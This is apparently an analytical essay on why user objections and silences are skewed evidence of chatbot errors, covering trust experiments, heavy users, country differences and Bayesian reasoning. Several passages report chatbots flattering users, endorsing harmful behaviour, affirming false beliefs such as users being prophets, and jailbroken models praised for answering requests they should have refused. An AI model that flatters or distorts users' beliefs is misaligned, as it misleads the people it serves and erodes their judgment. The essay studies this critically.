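More surprisingly, people who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer, perhaps because the questions had plausible wrong answers that a little knowledge would support. For example, Asian elephants are better known than bottlenose dolphins for passing the mirror test, but the dolphins passed it first. People with higher chatbot literacy, measured by how well they said they understood seven AI-related terms, chose the correct answer more often when the chatbot was wrong and did no worse when it was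 right.

The decision to check an answer depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a source other than AI for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources. When asked afterwards how they had decided, 31 said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them by default.

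Checking did not always help. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but those who visited more ordinary websites were not. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. A user who has checked an answer may therefore raise a mistaken objection or become more confident in an error.

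The experiment measured disagreement rather than pushback. Nearly 60 per cent of the participants never sent the chatbot a message, so many of those who rejected its answers did so without telling it. The participants were also unusual, because most people who opened the survey left when they learned they would have to install the extension. Yazan and colleagues asked about confidence only after each answer, when some participants had already found a source that settled the question. Those participants may have become confident because they found the right answer, rather than rejecting the wrong one because they were confident.

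Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured confidence beforehand and found no such advantage. They had 200 people plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, with the option of seeing AI advice from which the researchers had removed one important step. Participants who were more confident in their own planning asked for the advice less often and copied less of it, but they were no more likely to include the missing step. The step appeared in 15 per cent of plans made with the advice and 30 per cent of those made without it. Colombatto and colleagues caution that, because so few plans included the step, they could have missed a modest effect of confidence.

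The experiment points to another selection effect, which occurs before the AI gives an answer. If confident people ask an AI for help less often, the people who receive its answers are on average less confident than the public, and possibly less inclined to object. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people would see the AI's advice, and seeing it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves.

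Confidence in the particular fact at issue seems to protect people from false claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which advisors argued for true and false claims. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in back-and-forth conversation with participants who were already confident in the true answer. When participants lacked that confidence or saw only static hints, advisors were just as effective when they argued for false claims.

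A confident objector is more likely to be right if the confidence comes from knowing the answer or having looked it up. There is little evidence that confidence in one's general ability is as good a sign. A developer who reads "I'm certain this is wrong" in a log cannot tell which kind of confidence the user has. Someone who last looked up a passport rule ten years ago, before it changed, may sound as certain as someone with the embassy's page open.

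### The chatbot's manner

How readily users doubt an answer also depends on the chatbot's tone. Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants used a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words to the same information. When the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for these participants as for those using the neutral version. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained their decisions, and four of them viewed it negatively.

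Researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia found a similar effect with health advice. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational version more credible. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that this held even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

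Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button they could click to check the information, or a button they had to click before continuing. The warning icon alone had no effect, and trust fell only among people who clicked. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so. Those people may have been suspicious already, but that cannot explain why trust also fell among people who had to click. Because the assistant never gave correct information, the experiment provides evidence about *h* but cannot show whether the button would also have made people doubt right answers, so *g* remains unknown.

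Both experiments imply that a developer who makes a chatbot friendlier could reduce objections without correcting a single error.

### Unwelcome answers

Users may also object because they dislike what an answer says. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Elsweiler and colleagues in which people failed to fact-check results that confirmed their beliefs. If users check mainly the answers they dislike, they will miss errors in the answers they like and object to unwelcome answers that are correct.

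For example, travellers with four months left on their passports would be glad to read that three are enough. If the chatbot had correctly said they needed six, they would have had a strong reason to look for a second opinion, and some might have found an outdated page and disputed the right answer. Their motive would lower *h* among the people the error harms most, and raise *g*.

Motive can also make objections depend more on the audience than on whether the answer is correct. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether a new law has reduced crime; 800 hope that it has and 200 hope that it has not. Whatever the truth, 4 per cent of users object to an unwelcome answer and 1 per cent to a welcome one. If the chatbot says the law worked, it will receive 16 objections, 8 from each group. If it says the law did not work, it will receive 34, with 32 from the first group and 2 from the second. The second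 answer draws more than twice as many objections even if it is correct. Real users are unlikely to be so indifferent to the truth, but on contested subjects the number of objections will partly reflect what users wanted to hear.

Users' motives for praise can also differ between services. Liu and colleagues compared feedback in WildChat with feedback in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people test and rank AI models. In both, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised replies came from attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules), and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Requests that led to praise were the worst written in LMSYS but the best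 written in WildChat, where the praise may reflect real satisfaction with good answers to demanding questions.

Liu and colleagues found little sign that complaints came mainly from users whom the model had refused. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies in both collections and were about as common before complaints as before praise or in random samples. In LMSYS, though not in WildChat, the requests that led to complaints were somewhat worse written than average, which may explain some of the dissatisfaction. These comparisons rely on GPT-4o-mini to identify feedback, and it found only 36 per cent of the feedback in conversations that the researchers had labelled in full by hand. The feedback it missed may have differed from the feedback it found.

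The researchers also trained two small models on this feedback, teaching them to imitate replies that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. The results were mixed, which shows that a reaction may reveal little about quality. Vicuna-7b's score on a test of difficult requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. The other model improved slightly with the LMSYS feedback and much more with WildChat's.

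In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to requests that had drawn complaints, and separately to requests chosen at random. If complaints showed where a model most needed help, training on the first set should have worked better. On the difficult test, training on the random set worked at least as well in every comparison. Users' motives for complaining are one possible reason, but Liu and colleagues suggest another, which is that the test rewards following clear instructions closely, and learning from complaints may not teach this.

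### Satisfied but misled

Some users whom an AI harms don't want to object, because they like what it told them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. (Mrinank Sharma, who led this study, is not the Sharma who led the interviews in *Feedback by Design*.) They searched for conversations in which the AI risked distorting the user's beliefs about reality, making moral judgments on the user's behalf, or taking over personal decisions and actions. For example, Claude told some users that they really were prophets, declared other users' partners "toxic", and wrote breakup messages for people to send word for word.

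Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Users often asked for this kind of help and seldom resisted it.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. This held across subject areas. Searching the thumbs-down ratings is therefore a poor way for a developer to find these conversations.

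When there were signs that the harm had happened, approval fell well below the baseline among users who had acted on Claude's moral judgments or sent its messages, but stayed above it among users who had come to believe something false. The drop is partly a matter of definition, because the signs of harm often included regret, as when one user said of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". The continued approval is more worrying for anyone who relies on pushback, because people who have adopted a false belief don't know there is anything to object to. Regret that came a week later, in another conversation or in none, would not appear in the data.

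Sharma and colleagues warn that people who choose to rate a conversation differ from users in general, and that the ratings may overrepresent problematic interactions. Anthropic expects them to overrepresent both notably good and notably bad conversations. A higher approval rate therefore does not necessarily mean that users are more satisfied. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 conversations, 700 users are pleased and 300 are not. In the first group, 2 per cent of the pleased users and 5 per cent of the others rate the conversation, which gives 14 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, or 48 per cent approval. The second group consists of emotional conversations about relationships, and 4 per cent of the pleased users rate them, while the rate among the others is still 5 per cent. This gives 28 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, or 65 per cent approval.

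The comparison is also limited because a rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have clicked thumbs-up for a helpful reply unrelated to the risky one. It also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The finding therefore shows that many of the users at risk approved of the conversation enough to give it a thumbs-up, but it does not prove that users prefer to be misled.

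Selection also makes the trend over time harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, but Sharma and colleagues point out that this could happen without any change in the risk. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so everything else makes up a larger share of the feedback. If 5 of 100 ratings concern risky conversations and 60 concern basic failures, halving the basic failures leaves 70 ratings and raises the risky share from 5 to about 7 per cent. The researchers could not determine how much of the increase came from this effect, from changes in who gives feedback, or from a real change in how people use Claude.

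Users who like being agreed with may also stay longer. A study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that chatbots took the user's side in personal disputes more often than people did, and sometimes endorsed harmful behaviour. According to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*, users found the flattering answers more trustworthy and were more likely to come back. Complaints can fall when dissatisfied users leave, and would fall further if users who like agreement kept returning.

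## Heavy users, countries and communities

Suppose a travel agent asks a chatbot about passport rules 100 times in a month and a holidaymaker asks once. If both would dispute 2 per cent of the answers, the agent will make two objections on average and the holidaymaker 0.02, even though the agent is no more critical. Similarly, a country where most people use chatbots will tend to produce more objections per head than one where few people do. Pooled objections can therefore reflect the experience of a few heavy users, countries or communities more than that of users in general.

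### How heavy users differ

This imbalance would matter less if heavy users, who are active on many days or in many conversations, asked the same kinds of question as everyone else. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared heavy and light users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have included few heavy users. Instead, the researchers sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to a final group of 50 or more. The sample included 11,905 people, who held 812,650 conversations between April and September 2024. The researchers left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, to follow most people from their first conversation.

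People who used Copilot on more days had more conversations per day, sent more messages in each one and wrote longer sentences. They also asked about different subjects. The table shows the percentage of conversations on five subjects among light users (active on 1 to 10 days) and heavy users (26 days or more), with light users of WildChat for comparison.

| Subject | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
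|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Shopping | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Home and car | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Travel made up nearly three times as large a share of light users' conversations as of heavy users'. If heavy users supply most of the objections, travel errors, such as those about passports, will be underrepresented among them, even if everyone is equally ready to object.

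A language model also labelled heavy users' tasks as completed more often, by 19 percentage points for summaries and 4 points for factual lookups. But when Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled 300 WildChat conversations by hand, the model's labels matched one researcher's 52 per cent of the time and the other's 39 per cent. The model often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no definite task and had only typed something like "Hi". The researchers therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the task was, so the higher completion rates do not show that heavy users receive fewer wrong answers.

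Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days on Copilot to test whether heavy users had become different with practice. People who became heavy users already differed from the others in the first quarter, and they changed little afterwards. Over a person's time on Copilot, messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex and task completion rose by 2 per cent at most. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes.

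*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found similar stability in how 7,955 WildChat users worded their opening requests. Most settled into a pattern within a few conversations, although they began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Some evidence does suggest that users learn. In its March Economic Index report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjustment for task, model, country and other factors. Anthropic suggests that these users may have learned from experience, but notes that people who got poor results may have left. The Copilot data suggest that lasting differences between people are the more likely explanation, though those data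 come from another product and an earlier period.

None of these studies measured whether people's readiness to object is equally stable. If it is, light users will not object more as they gain experience, and the objection rate will change when the mix of users changes. On Copilot, the population changed about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers had different habits from earlier users. Suppose heavy users object in 4 per cent of their conversations and light users in 1 per cent. If an influx of newcomers reduces heavy users' share of conversations from 50 to 30 per cent, the overall objection rate will fall from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. The developer might credit the drop to a recent update, even though the answers are no better and nobody has changed their behaviour.

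### WildChat's unusual users

Much of the research on how users react to errors relies on WildChat, including Potts and Sudhof's estimate that most failures are invisible. Hicke and Tomlinson tested how closely WildChat resembles ordinary use by comparing its mix of tasks and subjects with Copilot's. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is zero when they are identical. For tasks, the divergence from WildChat was 0.34 for Copilot's light users and 0.26 for Copilot's heavy users. For subjects, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat is therefore closer to heavy use than to light use, though not very close to either. Hicke and Tomlinson think this is probably because people reached WildChat through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data.

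Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed towards "more casual use", which seems to contradict this. But its baseline is Anthropic's own product, which attracts a lot of professional work, while the baseline here is Copilot's light users, who often wanted a quick fact or a website. A collection full of stories and role-play can look casual compared with professional work and intensive compared with quick lookups.

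Potts and Sudhof found that failures are more often visible when users are more fluent. If WildChat's users are also more fluent than most, this suggests that the share of invisible failures is even higher among ordinary users. But frequent use does not guarantee fluency, and Hicke and Tomlinson give no objection rates for either group.

A few people can also change what a collection appears to be about. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that 34 per cent of more than 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations involved fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1 per cent. One person used more than 30 conversations to request versions of a story about a news editor who travels back in time to prevent her parents' forced marriage.

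Both percentages are correct. A company needs the first to know how much of its computing power goes on fiction, since every conversation uses some, and the second, which gives each person equal weight, to know what its users typically do.

Repeated requests like these are also hard to interpret as pushback. Gupta and colleagues call people who ask for the same story over and over "infinite story demanders". Some may be dissatisfied with every version, but the researchers argue that many enjoy the variations. A developer who counted each repeat as an objection could record 30 complaints from one satisfied reader.

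### The effective number of people

The effective number of people measures how far a few users dominate a pool. If user *i* made *nᵢ* objections, it is

effective number = (Σ*nᵢ*)² / Σ*nᵢ*²

where Σ means the sum over all users who objected. Suppose one user makes 100 objections and 100 others make one each. The developer has 200 objections from 101 people, but the effective number is

200² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = 40,000 / 10,100 ≈ 4

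The pool is about as concentrated as one in which four people made 50 objections each. If you pick an objection at random, put it back and pick again, the chance that both picks came from the same user is 10,100 in 40,000, or roughly one in four. With four equally active people, the chance would be exactly one in four.

The effective number also determines the chance error when each person always makes the same kind of complaint. Suppose half of all users complain only about facts and the other half only about tone, and the developer wants to estimate the share of complaints about facts. With one objection from each of 200 people, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, would be 3.5 percentage points. In the pool with one dominant user it is 25 points, because the estimate depends largely on what that user complains about.

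Real people complain about more than one thing, so their extra objections add some information. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two objections from the same user, which is 0 if they are no more alike than objections from different users and 1 if they are always alike. For estimating a share, the 200 objections are then worth

200 / (1 + 49.5*ρ*)

independent ones. The 49.5 comes from dividing the sum of squares, 10,100, by the 200 objections and subtracting 1. The result is 200 when *ρ* is 0, about 34 when it is 0.1 and about 4 when it is 1. Even a weak resemblance between one person's complaints therefore removes most of the benefit of having so many. The stable habits that Hicke and Tomlinson and Zhu and colleagues observed suggest that *ρ* is above zero, but they did not measure it for objections.

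In WildChat, the concentration of conversations is extreme. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, counted 2,641,054 users in its largest version, nearly 95 per cent of whom had only one conversation. The mean was 1.8 conversations per user and the standard deviation was 247.9. Those figures are enough to calculate the effective number, because the formula can also be written as

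effective number = number of users / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

This gives about 140 effective users out of more than 2.6 million. The figure is based on conversations, so the number for objections could be higher or lower. It also exaggerates how much individual people dominate, because WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. One address may belong to a whole office or to a program that sends thousands of automated requests. Before their analysis, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked shared or were unusually busy. These were less than 0.2 per cent of the addresses but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, more than a fifth of the total.

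### Capping each user's count

A developer can limit the influence of heavy users by capping how many objections it counts from each person. The cap has the following effects in the example with one dominant user.

| Cap per user | Objections counted | Effective number of people | Dominant user's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 110 | 61 | 9% |
| 5 | 105 | 88 | 5% |
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 1% |

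Even a loose cap of ten objections per user raises the effective number from 4 to 61, although the busiest user still counts ten times as much as anyone else. The cap also limits the damage from one person with a grudge or a faulty program that presses thumbs-down on every answer. The developer should choose at random which objections to keep, because a person's first ten may differ from later ones.

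Some of the objections that a cap discards may be valuable. If the dominant user is a travel agent who has found 100 different false passport rules, a cap of one objection per user discards 99 reports of real errors. A developer can use the full list to find particular mistakes and the capped list to estimate how common each type of complaint is among people who object.

A cap of one also changes what the numbers measure, from the share of objections that concern travel to roughly the share of objectors who have complained about travel. An error that harms one person 100 times then counts the same as an error that harms someone once.

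Heavy users remain overrepresented even with a cap of one, because they have more chances to object at least once. Consider two users who each dispute 2 per cent of wrong answers, one of whom receives 100 wrong answers and the other only one. If each decision to object is independent, the chance that the first user appears in the pool is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

The second user's chance is 0.02. The cap reduces the first user's expected advantage from 100 times to about 43 times. No cap can make up for people who never object, because they have no objections to count.

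A developer also has to recognise the same person each time. Copilot's records link conversations through logins and cookies, which is fairly reliable. A developer who applies a cap using only internet addresses could count a university's students as one person and someone who uses a phone and a laptop as two.

### Where the users are

Capping does nothing about the second distortion, in which some places supply many of the people. The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, by Anthropic (2026), measures how intensively each country uses Claude:

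usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as expected for its population. Denmark's was 2.1 in November 2025. Income per head accounts for much of the variation between countries. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) put Singapore at 4.6, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2 in data from August 2025. By these figures, an average working-age person in Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as one in Nigeria.

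This gap can hide large differences in the quality of answers. Suppose people in two countries with usage indices of 4.6 and 0.2 hold 4,600 and 200 conversations per million working-age residents. The AI gives a wrong answer in 2 per cent of conversations in the first country and 10 per cent in the second, perhaps because it knows less about local rules. Users in both countries object to 5 per cent of wrong answers and never to right ones. The first country then produces 4.6 objections per million working-age residents and the second produces one, although each conversation in the second is five times as likely to include a wrong answer.

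Anthropic lists the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the countries with the most Claude use in total. India ranks second because it has so many people, even though its use per person is low. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up more than half of Indian use, compared with about a third worldwide, so objections from India may be better evidence about code than about what most Indians would want from a chatbot.

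Claude use has become slightly more concentrated. In the March edition of the Economic Index, the top 20 countries accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45 per cent three months earlier. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia came first in the latest edition, published in June, with more than six times the use expected for its population. These figures cover only Claude, and other chatbots may be popular in different places.

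Occupations and other communities are unevenly represented too. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. About 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers, and only 12 per cent were women. Women handed over whole tasks less often than men, even men in similar occupations, and spent more time in chat, which may give them more opportunities to object. But people chose whether to answer the survey, and Anthropic excluded those with fewer than five sessions, so women's share of all Claude users could be quite different.

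Members of a community may also object for shared reasons. Suppose 200 people make one objection each, but 100 of them are responding to a post on the same forum and the others have no connection to one another. The effective number is 200 when counted by user but about 4 when counted by community, the same as when one person made 100 objections. Capping objections per user would not change this pool, and a developer who did not know about the forum would have no reason to suspect a problem.

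### Do some countries object more?

The differences between countries described so far come from how many people use AI. Users in some countries may also be more willing to challenge what it tells them. Shao and colleagues' Stanford study of Claude conversations offers indirect evidence. It compared 19 countries, each with at least 2,000 conversations, using an index from the consultancy Oxford Insights of how well governments can use AI for public benefit.

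In countries with higher scores, a larger share of users sought to understand the AI's output (*r* = 0.54, *p* = 0.018), and a smaller share used it directly without changes (*r* = −0.46, *p* = 0.049). The correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and *p* is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The AI taught or explained things about equally often everywhere, so the differences seem to come from how people used its answers.

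With only 19 countries, these correlations are imprecise. A standard calculation gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.8 for the first. Shao and colleagues tested three correlations, and a common correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which neither of these two meets.

Even a precise correlation would be weak evidence about objections, because someone who asks for an explanation may believe the answer, and someone who copies an answer directly may have checked it elsewhere and found it correct. The study has separate categories for criticising and rejecting output, but its comparison of countries does not cover them. The index also rates governments, and a country's Claude users may have little in common with its average citizen.

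Appel and colleagues provide some support for the pattern. They found that people in countries with low Claude use were more likely to delegate complete tasks, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. But their category of delegated work includes "feedback loops", where a user gives Claude a task and then tells it what to change, so some conversations that contain objections count as delegation.

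Anthropic found much smaller differences between languages in its AI Fluency Index. Most of the behaviours it tracked varied by 3 percentage points or less across English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and German. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the results do not depend much on language or culture.

However, 3 points can be a large difference for an uncommon behaviour. If 10 per cent of users question the AI's reasoning in one language and 13 per cent do so in another, the second group does it 30 per cent more often. The same report highlights a 3.1-point drop in questioning when Claude produces code or documents. The comparison also leaves out languages such as Hindi and Arabic, and it combines countries that share a language, so English speakers in Nigeria and Australia are counted together. It therefore does not contradict the Stanford results, which compare countries.

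Selection may even affect the tools researchers use for such comparisons. Anthropic checked its new classifiers for the January Economic Index against a small set of Claude.ai conversations in which users had given feedback, because the feedback gave its staff permission to read the text. Anthropic acknowledges that these conversations do not fully represent its traffic. If people in some countries rarely give feedback, researchers are less likely to find a classifier's errors on conversations from those countries.

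None of these studies reports how often people object to or rate an AI's answers by country, language, gender or age. Karnam and colleagues collected data that could provide a first estimate. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users from the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain, recorded their age and gender, and paid them to donate their conversations. For another dollar, participants could add the list of replies they had rated. The paper examines what people used ChatGPT for and how they related to it, but does not compare these ratings between groups. With 24 participants from France and four aged 65 or over, such a comparison could have detected only very large differences.

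A larger study would also need to check the answers for accuracy, since users in one country may object more often just because the chatbot makes more mistakes in their language.

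## What an objection or a silence is worth as evidence

Whoever makes it, an objection is useful evidence of error only if users object more readily to wrong answers than to right ones. Take a single answer that a chatbot gives to many people, like the three-month passport rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

odds of error after = odds of error before × P(evidence | wrong) / P(evidence | right)

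The odds of error are the chance that the answer is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. Statisticians call the fraction that multiplies them the likelihood ratio. For an objection it is *h*/*g*, and for a silence it is (1 − *h*)/(1 − *g*). If *h* is 1 per cent and *g* is 0.2 per cent, then

Objection: 0.01 / 0.002 = 5

Silence: 0.99 / 0.998 = 0.992

Suppose the developer starts with a 5 per cent chance that the answer is wrong, or odds of 1 to 19. One objection raises the odds to 5 to 19, a chance of about 21 per cent, so the answer is still probably right. One silence lowers the chance from 5 to 4.96 per cent, so it takes about 200 silences to cancel one objection.

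If an objection is evidence of an error, silence must be evidence against one, for a reason given in an essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning. The chance of error before any user reacts is a weighted average of the chance after an objection and the chance after silence, so if one is higher than the starting point, the other must be lower. How much lower depends on how likely an error was to prompt an objection.

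The small amount of evidence from each silence also accumulates. If users decide independently, 100 silences multiply the odds of error by 0.45, 1,000 by 0.0003, and 10,000 by about 10⁻³⁵. The last figure would make the answer more certain than almost anything people believe. That result is absurd because the calculation treats *h* as known and users as independent.

What the twelve objections in the passport case imply depends heavily on the objection rates. At the rates above, 10,000 users would make about 100 objections to a wrong answer and 20 to a right one. Twelve is low even for a right answer, so the developer should conclude that the rule is almost certainly correct. But the actual rates in that case were 0.12 and 0.02 per cent, which would produce about 12 objections to a wrong answer and two to a right one. At those rates, the same twelve objections multiply the odds of error by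 about 100,000. A single objection has a similar effect in both calculations, multiplying the odds of error by five in the first and six in the second. The results differ because of the 9,988 silences, which are much weaker evidence that the answer is right when users rarely object even to wrong answers.

### Errors that nobody can see

Some errors are invisible to everyone who receives them. A traveller given an outdated rule, for example, may find it repeated on every website they are likely to consult. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a 2026 study that included a fact-check of 50 conversations, found chatbots repeating "zombie statistics", false figures that sometimes appear even in reputable sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. A user who looked up one of these figures could become more confident that it was true.

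Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that, if the answer is wrong, nobody in this audience could detect the error. In that case users would object to it exactly as often as to a right answer, so *h* = *g* and silence is no evidence at all. Otherwise *h* is 1 per cent as before. After *n* silences the likelihood ratio is

0.9 × 0.992ⁿ + 0.1

The first term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the second stays where it is.

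| Silent users | Odds multiplied by, if *h* is certainly 1% | Odds multiplied by, with a 10% chance that *h* = *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻³⁵ | 0.10 |

Total silence can therefore cut the odds of error only to about a tenth of their starting value. A developer who started with a 5 per cent chance of error would end at about 0.5 per cent, whether 1,000 users stayed silent or a billion. Even 1,000 silent users are enough to rule out nearly all the errors this audience could have caught, so if the answer is still wrong, there is a better than 99 per cent chance that the error is one these users cannot see.

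The 10 per cent is a judgment about the audience and the subject, and more silence from the same audience can't improve it. It might be far lower for a recipe that thousands of people cook, and could be well over half for a claim about a rare drug interaction. Only someone with another way of detecting the error, such as a pharmacist or a person with access to the official rule, can lower the odds below the floor.

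### How the evidence arrived

The same observation can support different conclusions depending on what produced it. The Monty Hall problem is the standard example. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is and never reveals it, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers the contestant a switch to door 2.

If the car is behind door 1, the host could open door 2 or door 3 and would open door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. The evidence is twice as probable in the second case, so switching wins two times in three. But suppose the host had forgotten where the car was, chose between doors 2 and 3 at random, and happened to reveal a goat. That outcome is equally probable with the car behind door 1 or door 2, so switching gains nothing. The contestant sees the same goat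 with either host, and has to know how the host chose to tell whether switching helps.

If an answer is shown 10,000 times in a week and the developer receives no objections, that silence is evidence about the answer as long as the thumbs-down button was working. If the button was broken and nobody was reading the conversations, the developer would have received no objections whatever the answer said.

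People easily mistake an uninformative signal for evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that used photographs and technical specifications. The researchers arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the photographs and specifications agreed. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants who could see this agreement still followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. A developer who takes silence for approval without checking whether anyone could have objected makes a similar mistake.

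The philosopher Elliott Sober has used likelihoods to work out when missing evidence matters. Finding a fossil intermediate between two living species favours the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one must count against it, though perhaps only slightly. According to Sober, an observation selection effect can remove the evidence altogether, as with the catch from Eddington's net.

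Sober adds that people should describe what they observed as fully as they can. Someone who finds no intermediate fossil has usually found other fossils, and those may support a different conclusion than the missing intermediate does alone. Similarly, when users don't object to an answer, what they say next can still be evidence. One traveller asks the chatbot how to renew a passport that expires in five months, which suggests that something has made them doubt the three-month rule. Another thanks it and asks about hotels. Recording both as "no objection" loses most of the difference between them.

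People can also see a selection effect where there is none. Sober's reasoning implied that a prisoner who survives a firing squad cannot treat survival as evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, since a dead prisoner would have observed nothing. Jonathan Weisberg replies in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that this reasoning would rule out plainly correct inferences and that it confuses which facts to take as background. The prisoner's survival was in doubt before the shots, so it is evidence for an explanation that made it likely.

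A support worker who reads only the complaints queue could make the same mistake by dismissing a complaint about the passport rule because everything in the queue is a complaint. That complaint is still evidence against the rule, because it was five times as likely to arrive if the rule was wrong. The worker can take for granted that the queue holds only complaints, but not that one of them would be about this rule.

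### People who would have disagreed

Philosophers have argued over whether people who would disagree with a belief, but never get the chance to, count as evidence against it. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, imagines a tyrant who has killed everyone who would dissent on some issue. The resulting consensus has nothing to do with what is true, so actual disagreement can't always count for more than disagreement that might have happened. But the mere possibility that someone irrational would object is no reason for doubt. Kelly concludes that possible disagreement matters according to how good the dissenters' reasons would be. Once a person has weighed those reasons, the number of people who hold them adds no further evidence.

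Kelly supports this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that has long divided philosophers. Kelly imagines a world with the same arguments, where everyone who studies the puzzle happens to find one side more convincing. A student there who has worked through all the arguments has no better reason to join that side than a student in the real world.

On this view, once the developer has read the embassy's website, the 9,988 silences add no support for the three-month rule. But Kelly's argument is about people who have examined the same evidence, and Kelly accepts that it makes sense to defer to someone better informed. A developer who does not know the rule and has only a thumbs-down as evidence still needs to know how many people objected and how they came to object.

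The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gives absent dissenters more weight. In the abstract of a 2014 article, reproduced in PhilArchive's *Results for 'counterfactual philosophers'*, he argues that reflecting on philosophers "who could have been working among us but aren't" can lead people to give up philosophical beliefs. Such philosophers might have produced objections that nobody has yet thought of. Similarly, a chatbot's users may not include the relevant experts. If no border officials use it, the lack of objections to a passport rule may depend more on who was asking than on whether the rule is correct. This is one way to arrive at the 10 per cent chance of an undetectable error.

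Without a limit, though, this thought would undermine every answer, because we can always imagine an expert who would reject it. Barnett and Li try to find that limit in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*. They start from conciliationism, the view that people should become less confident, or suspend judgment, when they find that someone equally reliable disagrees. In their version of the tyrant story, 1,000 people who would have believed a claim are dead, and the 1,000 survivors all reject it. The survivors know what the dead would have thought and should take it into account. But someone who merely realises that an equally reliable person could have disagreed has learned nothing about what such people tend to think.

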